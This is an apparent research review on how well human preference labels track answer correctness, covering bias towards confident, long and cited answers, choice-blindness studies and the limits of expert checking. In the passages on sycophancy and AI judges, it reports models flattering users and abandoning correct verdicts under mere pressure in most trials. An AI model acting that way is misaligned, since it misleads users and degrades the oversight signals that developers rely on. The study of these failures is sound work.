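The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers used their own ratings as the expert standard. They knew the hypothesis and accept that their ratings are "not strictly an unbiased set". The samples were also small. If the researchers divided the 300 examples evenly among the five versions, 24.6% comes to about 15 outputs and 12.5% to about 7. The gap between what annotators and researchers found is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. The rates are also for models from 2023, which made more factual errors than current ones.

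One study suggests that expressing doubt reduces people's reliance on an answer more than expressing certainty increases it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the first words of an AI's reply. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when those words expressed certainty, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the words expressed doubt. They also relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after a neutral opening such as "The answer is", so they seem to have treated the absence of doubt as confidence.

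Zhou and colleagues then searched four preference datasets for the same kinds of phrase. Hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. Plain text also did better than emphatic text, so annotators did not generally prefer phrases like "I'm 100% certain". This fits the assertiveness result if people are impressed by an authoritative tone throughout an answer rather than by a declaration of certainty. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of its labels may not be human choices.

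Feedback helps less than one might expect. In another of the experiments, participants played 50 rounds of a game in which they earned points for relying on the AI when it was right, and learned the result after each round. Five of the first 20 replies were confident and wrong, and people relied on such replies 73% of the time. In the later rounds, where the AI was confident only when it was right, they scored 86%, compared with 98% for people who had started with an underconfident AI. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the finding beyond English. Annotators who compare completions usually get no such feedback, so they have even less chance to learn that a confident model is often wrong.

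### Length, lists and citations look like care

A long answer with headings and sources looks as though someone put effort into it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. They compared responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person, and adjusted for which model wrote each one. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. Responses that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, while lists and headings went with 1.93 more points. When both responses came from the same model, length still went with 1.84 more points.

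Participants had said beforehand that they wanted "factual and informative responses", rating the importance of this at 88.7 out of 100 on average. When they later described the responses they had chosen, they tended to see longer ones as more factual and informative. This perception had almost no link with a rough measure of factual density based on numbers and capitalised words. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the responses were true, and a longer response may really be more informative. But a reader who judges both qualities by length will also credit a long, wrong answer with accuracy.

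Citations show the problem more directly, because a reader can check whether the source supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes.

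Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), which suggests that few of them opened the links. The researchers put the differences between answers on a common scale. One more unit of either kind of citation on that scale would turn an even split of votes into about 57 to 43. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A wrong answer, such as that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, would presumably gain votes if it included links to pages about ocean currents.

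These are correlations, and models that cite more may also give better answers in other ways. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. They had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. The effect of length also depended on the question, with a coefficient of 0.334 across all prompts but only 0.156 for factual lookups, where a short answer is often enough.

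Longer answers aren't always more convincing. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants decided whether an AI's answer was right. When it was wrong, they rejected an estimated 25% of short answers, 54% of medium-length ones and 31% of long ones. They accepted between 71% and 81% of correct answers, depending on length. The estimates are imprecise, and the ranges for short and long wrong answers overlap so much that it's unclear which were rejected more often. A short answer may offer too little to find fault with, and a long one may make the fault harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues also found that quality ratings rose with output length only until repetition began to annoy the annotators.

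Careful people are harder to fool when researchers isolate a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version was longer, used more jargon, was vaguer, was formatted as a list or agreed more with the user, while the rest of the content stayed roughly the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). But people chose lists about as often as the reward models did.

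The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train those reward models. When only one of two responses was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Ordinary responses differ in many ways, so the structured ones may also have had better content. The participants in the rewriting study may have been unusually careful. For four of the five features, they had passed a qualification test for AI tasks and had to justify each choice in detail. The researchers also warned them that careless work would be rejected. Annotators who have 80 seconds per pair and don't have to explain their choices might do worse.

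### Agreement pleases, but the evidence is mixed

To see what people reward in practice, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had released in 2022. GPT-4 judged which response in each pair was more truthful, better written, more polite and so on, for 23 features. The researchers then fitted a formula that works like the Bradley–Terry model but builds the score gap from the features:

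P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, estimated from the data. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices on new comparisons, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data did.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was stronger. People were also more likely to prefer a response that GPT-4 judged truthful. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but two features that each raised it from 50% to 56% would together raise it to about 62%. An answer that both agrees with the user and sounds authoritative could therefore be preferred to a more truthful one.

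In this dataset, the annotator also wrote the user's messages, so a response that matched the user's beliefs often matched the annotator's own. The annotator may have enjoyed the agreement, or may have held the same false belief and thought the response was correct. The analysis can't separate these two explanations.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found no preference for flattery among people who weren't its target. Their prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and annotators chose the more sycophantic response only about 50% of the time. Language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. The annotators had little reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary users who vote on replies to their own messages. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues,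 2025) points out that research on the subject doesn't evaluate how people perceive sycophantic answers. The evidence that models flatter, which includes *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), is better than the evidence that people reward them for it.

### The annotator wants something other than truth

Annotators can also knowingly choose the false answer. Suppose a parent asks for a one-line reply to a four-year-old who wants to know why the sky is blue. One completion is that the sky reflects the sea, and the other is about wavelengths. An annotator who knows the physics might still choose the first because a small child will understand it. If a user proudly explains their own theory that the sky reflects the sea, an annotator might choose a warm reply that ignores the error over a curt correction.

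Suppose annotators value correctness at 1.5 points and kindness at 2 points. A kind, wrong reply would then score 0.5 points higher than an unkind, correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the kind, wrong reply about 62% of the time, even though they all value correctness. A reply that was both correct and kind would score higher than either.

The annotators whose ratings Hosking and colleagues collected penalised refusals heavily, perhaps partly because of the same kind of trade-off. A user who asks for instructions gets none from "I'm not sure". If annotators penalise a refusal more than a factual error, they will sometimes prefer a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance. InstructGPT's training instructions would have encouraged this because they put helpfulness above truthfulness.

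People also differ in how long they like responses to be. In the data Chen and colleagues analysed, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed responses at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones, although the automatic search for these requests missed many and wrongly counted a few. People who had asked for shorter responses gave length less weight when they rated other conversations, so their choices reflected a real preference about length rather than a mistake.

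### When is it reasonable to rely on style?

Style often correlates with quality, so someone who lacks the time or knowledge to check an answer may do well to judge it by style. In the outputs that Hosking and colleagues examined themselves, the factual error rate was 18.6% for complex language and 25.0% for simple language. Zhou and colleagues found that models' answers to multiple-choice questions were right 53% of the time when worded confidently and 32% of the time when hedged.

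Suppose an annotator always picks the confident answer. Let c be the probability that a confident answer is right and h the probability that a hedged one is. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, then among pairs with exactly one right answer, the annotator picks it with probability

c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + h(1 − c)]

With c = 0.53 and h = 0.32, this gives 71%. The rule takes a second to apply and is much more accurate than guessing, so using it isn't foolish.

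The same rule would have misled annotators in the tone experiment. The researchers found no factual error in 75.4% of the authoritative outputs and 87.5% of the cautious ones. With c = 0.754 and h = 0.875, an annotator who always picked the authoritative output would choose the error-free one in only 30% of the pairs that had exactly one. The difference is partly because the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

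Trusting a confident tone works when a model sounds more confident in answers that are more likely to be right. In the tone experiment, a hidden instruction set the wording, so a confident tone no longer showed that the model was likely to be right. The same would happen if a model were trained to sound confident about everything. It also happens when someone selects an answer for its persuasiveness, as Sharma and colleagues did with their false paragraphs.

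Two answers from one strong model will usually be equally fluent, so an annotator who relies on fluency will have no basis for choosing between them, or will choose based on some small difference in layout. Developers most need reliable labels on difficult questions, where annotators are also least able to check the facts instead of judging by style.

### Right conclusions with bad reasoning

So far the wrong answer has mostly had a wrong conclusion or a wrong explanation that someone could look up. An answer can also reach the right conclusion through a faulty step, and a reader who already knows the conclusion has little reason to look for the fault. Consider two invented answers to the question of what colour a clear sky is at noon, and why:

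- The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red. It isn't violet because air scatters violet light less than blue.
- Air scatters the shortest visible wavelengths most, and violet has the shortest. The sky is therefore violet.

The first answer reaches the right conclusion but includes a false step, since air scatters violet light more than blue. The second starts from two true statements but reaches a false conclusion because it leaves out how the eye responds to the mixture of light. Almost every annotator will choose the first. They can see that the sky isn't violet, so they know the second answer must contain a mistake and may reread it to find the mistake, but they have no such reason to reread the first.

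Belief bias is the tendency to accept a weak argument because its conclusion is believable. It can save effort, because a believable conclusion is often true. But it makes a preference label weaker evidence about an answer's reasoning than about its conclusion. Someone who doesn't know whether the conclusion is true has more reason to examine the argument, since that is the only way to judge it, but is usually less able to spot a false step.

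Even when people set out to judge the reasoning, they see some faults more easily than others. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of arguments, some of which contained fallacies. They were more lenient towards hasty generalisations (drawing a broad conclusion from a few cases) and false dilemmas (offering two options when there are more) than towards slippery slopes and appeals to what most people think. They were about equally confident in their ratings whether or not the argument contained a fallacy. Labelling an argument as coming from a person or an AI also swayed their judgements.

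The false step about violet light does no harm if a developer wants only the colour of the sky, but it matters when someone applies the reasoning to another question. A reader who learned from the first answer that light scatters less at wavelengths shorter than blue would expect ultraviolet light to scatter even less. In fact it scatters more, which is one reason people can get sunburnt in the shade.

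## Can an annotator's stated reasons show whether a choice was sound?

An annotator who picks the answer about scattering may know the physics, like technical language or be guessing. The label is the same in each case, and more labels of the same sort don't help. To see why, suppose that an answer's score depends only on whether it is correct and whether it sounds confident:

score = w₁ × correct + w₂ × confident

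Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Suppose also that in every pair a developer has collected, the chosen answer was both correct and confident and the rejected answer was neither. The score gap is then w₁ + w₂ for every pair. Annotators who care only about correctness (w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0) and annotators who care only about confidence (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2) both produce a gap of 2. Even with a million such labels, the developer could learn the sum of the weights but not how it divides between them.

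The division matters once a confident wrong answer meets a hesitant right one, because the gap in favour of the wrong answer is then w₂ − w₁:

| Weight on correct | Weight on confident | Chance that a correct, confident answer beats one that is neither | Chance that a confident, wrong answer beats a hesitant, right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

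The developer could find the two weights by collecting labels on pairs like those in the last column. If annotators chose the confident, wrong answer in 30 of 100 such pairs, w₂ − w₁ would be ln(30/70), or about −0.85. Since the weights sum to 2, they would be about 1.42 for correctness and 0.58 for confidence. But building these pairs requires knowing which answer is right, and developers often collect preferences on questions where they don't know. It seems easier to ask annotators why they chose as they did.

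### Explanations can leave out the real cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic reason to doubt people's stated reasons for their choices. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said it hadn't mattered when asked directly.

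Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by recalling what happened in their minds. The explanation will be right when the real cause is a plausible one, and wrong when the real cause seems implausible, such as the chosen item's position on a table.

They tested this with a job application. Participants read a long file on a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor, and the researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then judged her and said how much each fact had influenced them. The researchers measured the real influence of each fact by comparing the judgements of people who had and hadn't read it. Reported and real influences correlated at 0.94 for judgements of her intelligence,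 but at −0.31 for how much participants liked her. Other people, who never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would affect them, did about as well on intelligence (0.98) and as badly on liking. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the exact values mean little, but the two groups were strikingly similar in accuracy.

For a factual question, "it was more accurate" is a more plausible reason for preferring an answer than "it had bullet points." If annotators give whichever reason sounds most plausible, those who care only about correctness and those swayed only by a confident tone might all write that the chosen answer was accurate. A developer could check for this by showing outsiders both answers, telling them which one the annotators preferred, and asking them to explain why. If the outsiders' explanations match the annotators', the annotators' explanations add little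 information beyond the answers and the choice itself.

Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their studies. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In other cases, the factor under study may have been only one of several causes, and participants may have been right to name another as more important. They also accept that people might do better if they were interrupted during a decision or trained to watch their own thinking.

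### How well do people know their own reasons?

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argued that shoppers in the stocking study were asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers tend to look at items one at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair if it is at least as good as the previous one. With four identical pairs, this shopper will always choose the last. The shopper did compare quality, so it is accurate for them to give quality as the reason and to deny that position mattered. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to conclude that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice. They add that later studies found people better than observers at explaining their own choices.

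*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, objects on related grounds that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. The pairs in the stocking study were also identical, so there was no good reason to choose one over the other. The study therefore shows little about choices between answers that really differ, such as "blue" and "green".

Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed, but McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, warn readers not to infer that no such influences exist. For a developer, whether the annotator was conscious of the rule matters less than whether the explanation reveals it. An annotator might pick the second of two equal answers because it was "at least as good" and write only "good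 quality". That report is honest, but the developer will not learn from it that the order decided the choice.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can report their reasons. Participants made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, such as the size of a home and the quality of its kitchen. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared the reported weights with those that best fitted the participants' choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

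About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. Participants also did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

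These results suggest that a form listing correctness, tone and length separately might reveal more than an empty text box. However, the participants were shown the attributes, while an annotator has to judge whether the answers are correct.

Suppose an annotator cares only about correctness and takes a confident tone as a sign of it. If asked for the two weights in the formula above, they would honestly report 2 for correctness and 0 for confidence. But their choices would follow weights of 0 and 2, because every confident answer would seem correct to them. They could know their own priorities perfectly and still not notice the mistake.

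### What people say they value and what their ratings reward

Chen and colleagues compared stated priorities with ratings for 1,396 people in PRISM. Before chatting with any model, participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then rated several responses to each of their opening prompts. Afterwards, they rated how well their favourite response did on each attribute and how much that attribute had mattered to their choice.

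If stated priorities guide ratings, people who say they care more about factuality should give more credit to factual responses. Chen and colleagues first used a formula to measure each attribute from the text. On average, people who put a higher priority on an attribute did not give detectably more credit to responses that scored higher on it. The extra credit was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08.

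Because the text measures were crude, Chen and colleagues also assessed each response by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote it. With this measure, the priorities did matter. People who cared more about an attribute gave an average of 0.93 extra points to models that others saw as strong on it. Part of the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for each model's general reputation for quality.

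The participants' choices partly matched their stated priorities. Those who said they valued factuality favoured models that seemed factual to others, though those models may not have made fewer errors. If long answers seem factual to everyone, people can follow their stated priorities and still reward length.

The reasons people gave for individual choices had the same limitation. The importance they gave an attribute in a choice had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well they thought the response did on it, where 0 means no association and 1 a very close one. The associations with measured features of the text were below 0.05. The 0.55 may be inflated because the two sets of questions were similarly worded and participants answered them together, after the conversation.

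The form didn't list length, the feature most strongly linked with ratings, so people couldn't name it there. The requests for shorter answers described earlier suggest that people can sometimes report such an influence when allowed to write freely.

Stated priorities also did little to help predict participants' preferences. A formula with no personal information ranked 65.8% of response pairs in the same order as the participant. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding the participant's stated priorities, and none detectably improved the predictions. The data date from late 2023, and participants typically had only six conversations each, so longer histories with current models might give a different result.

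### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person chose and ask them to explain their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it.

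Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they identified afterwards, the total was at most 26%. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. Their explanations for swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for real choices. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had originally chosen. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

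Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from the dataset Anthropic released in 2022. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the participant a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of the ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. The page didn't include the other response or indicate whether the participant had picked A or B.

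Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Language models, with some manual checking, sorted the justifications by which response they fitted:

| Justification | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the response shown was not the one chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
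| Too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases, a participant compared two responses to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The justification page instead showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness.

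Wu counts the swapped response as factually wrong. It is more muddled than plainly false, since "Lucifer" was also a Latin name for Venus as the morning star, and Venus is indeed the brightest natural object in the sky after the sun and moon. But the response doesn't explain how the name came to be attached to the Devil. The participant had just judged this response the worse of the two, then defended it with a detail from its text.

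Justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write. The lack of an objection is also poor evidence that the person chose the response on the page. Suppose a developer thinks the page is equally likely to show the chosen or the rejected response, and that people never object to a response they really chose. Since 91% of swaps go unnoticed, a justification with no objection raises the probability that the page shows the chosen response from 50% to only 1 / (1 + 0.91), or about 52%.

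### What does an unnoticed swap prove?

Wu's 91% is the share of swaps that people didn't challenge, not the share of choices that were unsound. Participants had already made their choices, so the swap didn't affect the original labels. The experiment is evidence about the explanations people write afterwards. In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately corrupted labels in training data to test what happens when labels are wrong.

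People may also have noticed a swap without saying so. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap while working, and nine others described the manipulation only in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have assumed that they had misclicked, or that they shouldn't dispute what the website showed them during a paid task. Wu also coded strictly, counting participants who criticised the response shown as not having noticed unless they said it was the wrong one.

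Participants had good reason to trust the page, since websites rarely misreport which button a user has pressed and participants could not look back at the two responses. Johansson and colleagues have "no doubt" that most of their own participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

Many of the pairs were probably closely matched. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who barely prefers one response has little reason to remember which it was or to protest when the other appears in its place. An annotator who had chosen "The sky is blue" would be much more likely to object if "The sky is green" were shown as their choice. But closeness can't fully explain the missed swaps, since people in the earlier experiment were no better at noticing them when the faces were very different.

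The sample is small, and Wu's margin of error for the 91% (86% to 94%) is too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, although each person contributed four. Even so, if people had objected twice as often, more than 80% of the swaps would still have gone unchallenged.

An annotator who fails to notice a swap may still have had a reason for the first choice. Suppose an annotator rejects the answer about the sea because deserts have blue skies too. A few seconds later, a page shows that answer as the annotator's choice, and the annotator skims it and writes "clear and easy to read". This written reason is worthless, even though the annotator had an excellent reason for the original choice.

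Wu's table supports this distinction. Of the 111 justifications that fitted one response or the other, 69 (62%) fitted the one the participant had actually chosen. These participants may have remembered their reasons and only glanced at the page. The other 42 fitted the swapped response and are the clear cases of people explaining a choice they never made. They make up 21% of the trials, far less than 91%.

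The vague justifications may be closer to non-attitudes. Wu accepts that having to write a justification could make participants either more careful or more willing to invent a reason. Ordinary preference collection often requires no explanation, so neither effect would arise there.

### Can AI judges report their own choices?

Developers also use language models to compare answers, and these judges can produce a reason for every verdict. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers on 200 pairs each. A model first chose a response and explained why. The experimenter then replied in one of three ways:

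- In the calm misattribution test, the reply named the response the model had rejected as the one it had preferred, and asked it to elaborate.
- In the pressure test, the reply named the model's choice correctly, but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.
- In the control, the reply named the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the calm misattribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Under pressure, the typical model gave way in 91.4% of trials. That figure excludes two models because a coding error mixed misattribution into their pressure tests.

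The comparison with people is uneven because the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, so it could detect the false statement by rereading that answer. Wu's human participants saw only one response and had no record of their choice. To find out what the models relied on, Wu ran a version in which they first gave their choice without an explanation. Four models then accepted the misattribution significantly more often, and for DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still detected it almost every time. So for some models, the written explanation helped mainly as a record of which response they had picked.

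Giving way under pressure is a different failure. The transcript correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but the model abandoned that choice. Changing a verdict can be sensible when two responses are close and someone offers an argument, but here the experimenter offered only an opinion. A judge that gives way nine times in ten will produce reasons for whichever response the user favours, so its second explanation does little to show which response is better.

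Wu also reports that models accepted the misattribution more often when their first preference was "weak", meaning that it disagreed with the original human label. A preference can be weak in this sense even when the model is confident in it. The models tested, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the strongest available, so the rates may not hold for current judges.

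### Reasons that someone else can check

An annotator's explanation may have been written by a chatbot. As noted earlier, some crowdworkers use language models to answer open-ended questions, and "Why did you choose this answer?" is one. Wu disabled copying and pasting, which makes it harder to insert a chatbot's text, but annotators can still retype it. A chatbot can write a fluent case for whichever answer the annotator chose, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could explain judgements they had never made.

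How much this matters depends on what the reason says. Some reasons describe the annotator's state of mind, and nobody else can confirm them. Others make a claim about the answers or the world, which anyone can check. These are invented examples:

| Stated reason | How another person could check it |
|---|---|
| "It felt more trustworthy." | They can't, because it describes the annotator's impression. |
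| "The sky is also blue over deserts, far from any sea." | Look at a photograph of a desert. |
| "The linked page gives a different number." | Open the page and read the cited line. |
| "The program crashes if the list is empty." | Run it with an empty list. |

An annotator's stated reason may be a false account of why they chose an answer and still be a good argument that the rejected answer is wrong. The point about deserts refutes the answer about the sea even if the annotator chose the other answer for its technical tone and thought of deserts only when asked for a reason, or if a chatbot supplied the point.

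A failing test shows that a program has a fault, and a cited line can show that an answer misquotes its source, but someone still has to run the test or look up the line. The test must also reflect the task, since a crash on an empty list doesn't matter if the program will never receive one.

A reason can be true and still fail to support the choice. The participant who praised the claim about brightness cited something true of Venus, but it didn't answer the question about Lucifer's name. A fault in one answer also doesn't make the other right. "The sky isn't green" is a sound objection to an answer that says the sky is green, but it doesn't support an answer that says the sky is violet.

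People defending a choice may also look for faults only in the answer they rejected. One of the invented answers above reached the right conclusion, that the sky is blue, but wrongly said that air scatters violet light less than blue. An annotator who preferred it could write a good criticism of the other answer and never mention this error. Asking annotators for the most serious fault in each answer would at least direct their attention to both.

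A checkable reason can also be evidence of what the annotator knows, depending on where its content comes from. Of the 100 invented annotators who compared the sea and scattering answers, 48 chose scattering, and 27 of those knew the physics while 21 didn't. The reason "It explains that short waves scatter more" is little help in telling these two groups apart, because anyone can copy it from the answer. Similarly, in 42 of Wu's justifications, participants drew on an answer they had rejected.

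Suppose instead that 18 of the 27 who knew the physics, and 2 of the 21 who didn't, gave a true and relevant fact that appeared in neither answer. A scattering label would then have a 90% chance (18 of 20) of coming from someone who knew the physics if it came with such a fact, and a 32% chance (9 of 28) if it didn't, compared with 56% for scattering labels in general. A developer could use this to decide whose labels to trust on similar questions.

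The answer about the sea won that invented vote by 52 to 48. A developer can find out that it is wrong if just one annotator mentions deserts and someone checks.

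## On which kinds of task do preferences stop tracking correctness?

Anyone who has seen a photograph of a desert can refute the claim that the sky gets its colour from the sea. Many of the tasks that people give to language models have no such quick test. Three questions help to predict how much a preference label will show about correctness on a given task:

- Is there a fact of the matter?
- Does the annotator have the knowledge and time to check it?
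- Does the annotator see everything that bears on it?

For the choice between a blue and a green sky, the answer to all three is yes, and an attentive annotator will usually choose correctly. Other tasks fail in different ways:

| Task | Fact of the matter? | Knowledge and time to check? | Sees everything relevant? | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Occasional slips |
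| Common misconception | Yes | Often not | Yes | Many annotators make the same wrong choice |
| Specialist question | Yes | Only some experts | Yes | Style stands in for accuracy |
| Long document or program | Yes | Only for a small part | In principle | Errors in the unchecked parts cost nothing |
| Work with hidden steps | Yes | Yes, if they could see it | No | Apparent success beats real success |
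| Advice with later consequences | Yes, eventually | Not yet | No | Optimistic advice wins |
| Unclear prompt | Only once someone fixes the meaning | Depends on the meaning | No, the user's intention is missing | Annotators answer different questions |
| Taste or values | Not entirely | Only for the factual part | Usually | Disagreement looks like error |

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists similar obstacles. An evaluator may see only part of what an AI did, or may see all of an attempted proof but lack the competence to tell whether it is correct. Real tasks often combine several obstacles. For example, a program that an AI agent writes over several hours is long, requires specialist knowledge and may depend on steps the annotator never sees.

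### Specialist questions

An annotator might compare two answers to the question "Why is the sky overhead still blue at sunset?" One credits scattering alone, and the other adds that ozone absorbs much of the orange and red light. The second answer is better, but an annotator who has learned about scattering, and would have rejected an answer that credits the sea, may confidently choose the first.

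Developers can hire specialists, but a specialist's knowledge also has limits. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared programs that simulate patients and said which was more realistic. One, a gastroenterologist, called the programs "comparable" in 22 of 41 scenarios, mostly ones outside gastroenterology. Without that option, the interface would have recorded these 22 abstentions as preferences, indistinguishable from the rest.

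Specialists also disagree about answers within their own profession. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five models had answered 200 clinical questions correctly. On average, two physicians agreed on 84% of the answers. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because two of the models gave correct answers only 14% and 17% of the time. For example, two people who each marked 85% of answers wrong at random would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.61, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

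The physicians agreed much less about how difficult each question was (0.21 on a similar scale), so a developer couldn't rely on one physician's judgment of a question's difficulty to decide which labels need a second opinion.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians agreed with one another's scores 77% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases. Anthropic's model Claude, acting as a judge, agreed with the physicians 82% of the time. The physicians' scores are the only standard in the comparison, so the higher figure doesn't show that Claude is the better judge.

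Reasoning seems harder to judge than conclusions. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel rescored 30 cases that expert panels had scored. The rank correlation between the two sets of human scores was 0.60 for the diagnosis and 0.44 for the reasoning. A group of language models agreed more closely with the original experts on both, at 0.68 and 0.66. Thirty cases are too few to establish how much lower human agreement is on reasoning, but the direction of the difference fits the earlier point that a reader can recognise a right conclusion without noticing a faulty step.

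The answers may also be better than anything the expert would write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians in 2024 could still improve older models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians' own answers on HealthBench, a test with some 48,000 medical scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 scored all the answers, including its own, though its judgements agreed with physicians' about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Much stronger models are now available. A physician may still recognise an excellent answer, but will find it harder to spot a subtle error in an answer that is better than their own.

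### Long documents and code

An annotator who knows enough to check every claim may have time to check only a few. Suppose two reports each contain 200 factual claims. Report A has 2 errors and report B has 10. The annotator checks 10 claims in each, picked at random. The chance of finding none of B's errors is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59

and the chance of finding neither of A's is about 0.90. The annotator will find more errors in B 38% of the time and more in A 6% of the time. In the remaining 56% of cases the counts are equal, usually at zero, and the annotator has to choose on some other basis. If B is the better-looking report and looks decide the ties, B will win about 62% of the time despite having five times as many errors.

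A skilled annotator would do better than this by first checking the claims that look doubtful. An annotator who checks names and dates because they are quick to look up would do worse if the errors are in the argument.

A single serious fault is even easier to miss. If one line of a 2,000-line program deletes the wrong file, an annotator who reads 100 lines at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. Running the program is also sampling, because it shows only what happens with the inputs the annotator tries.

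The work that annotators would have to check is getting longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long skilled people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

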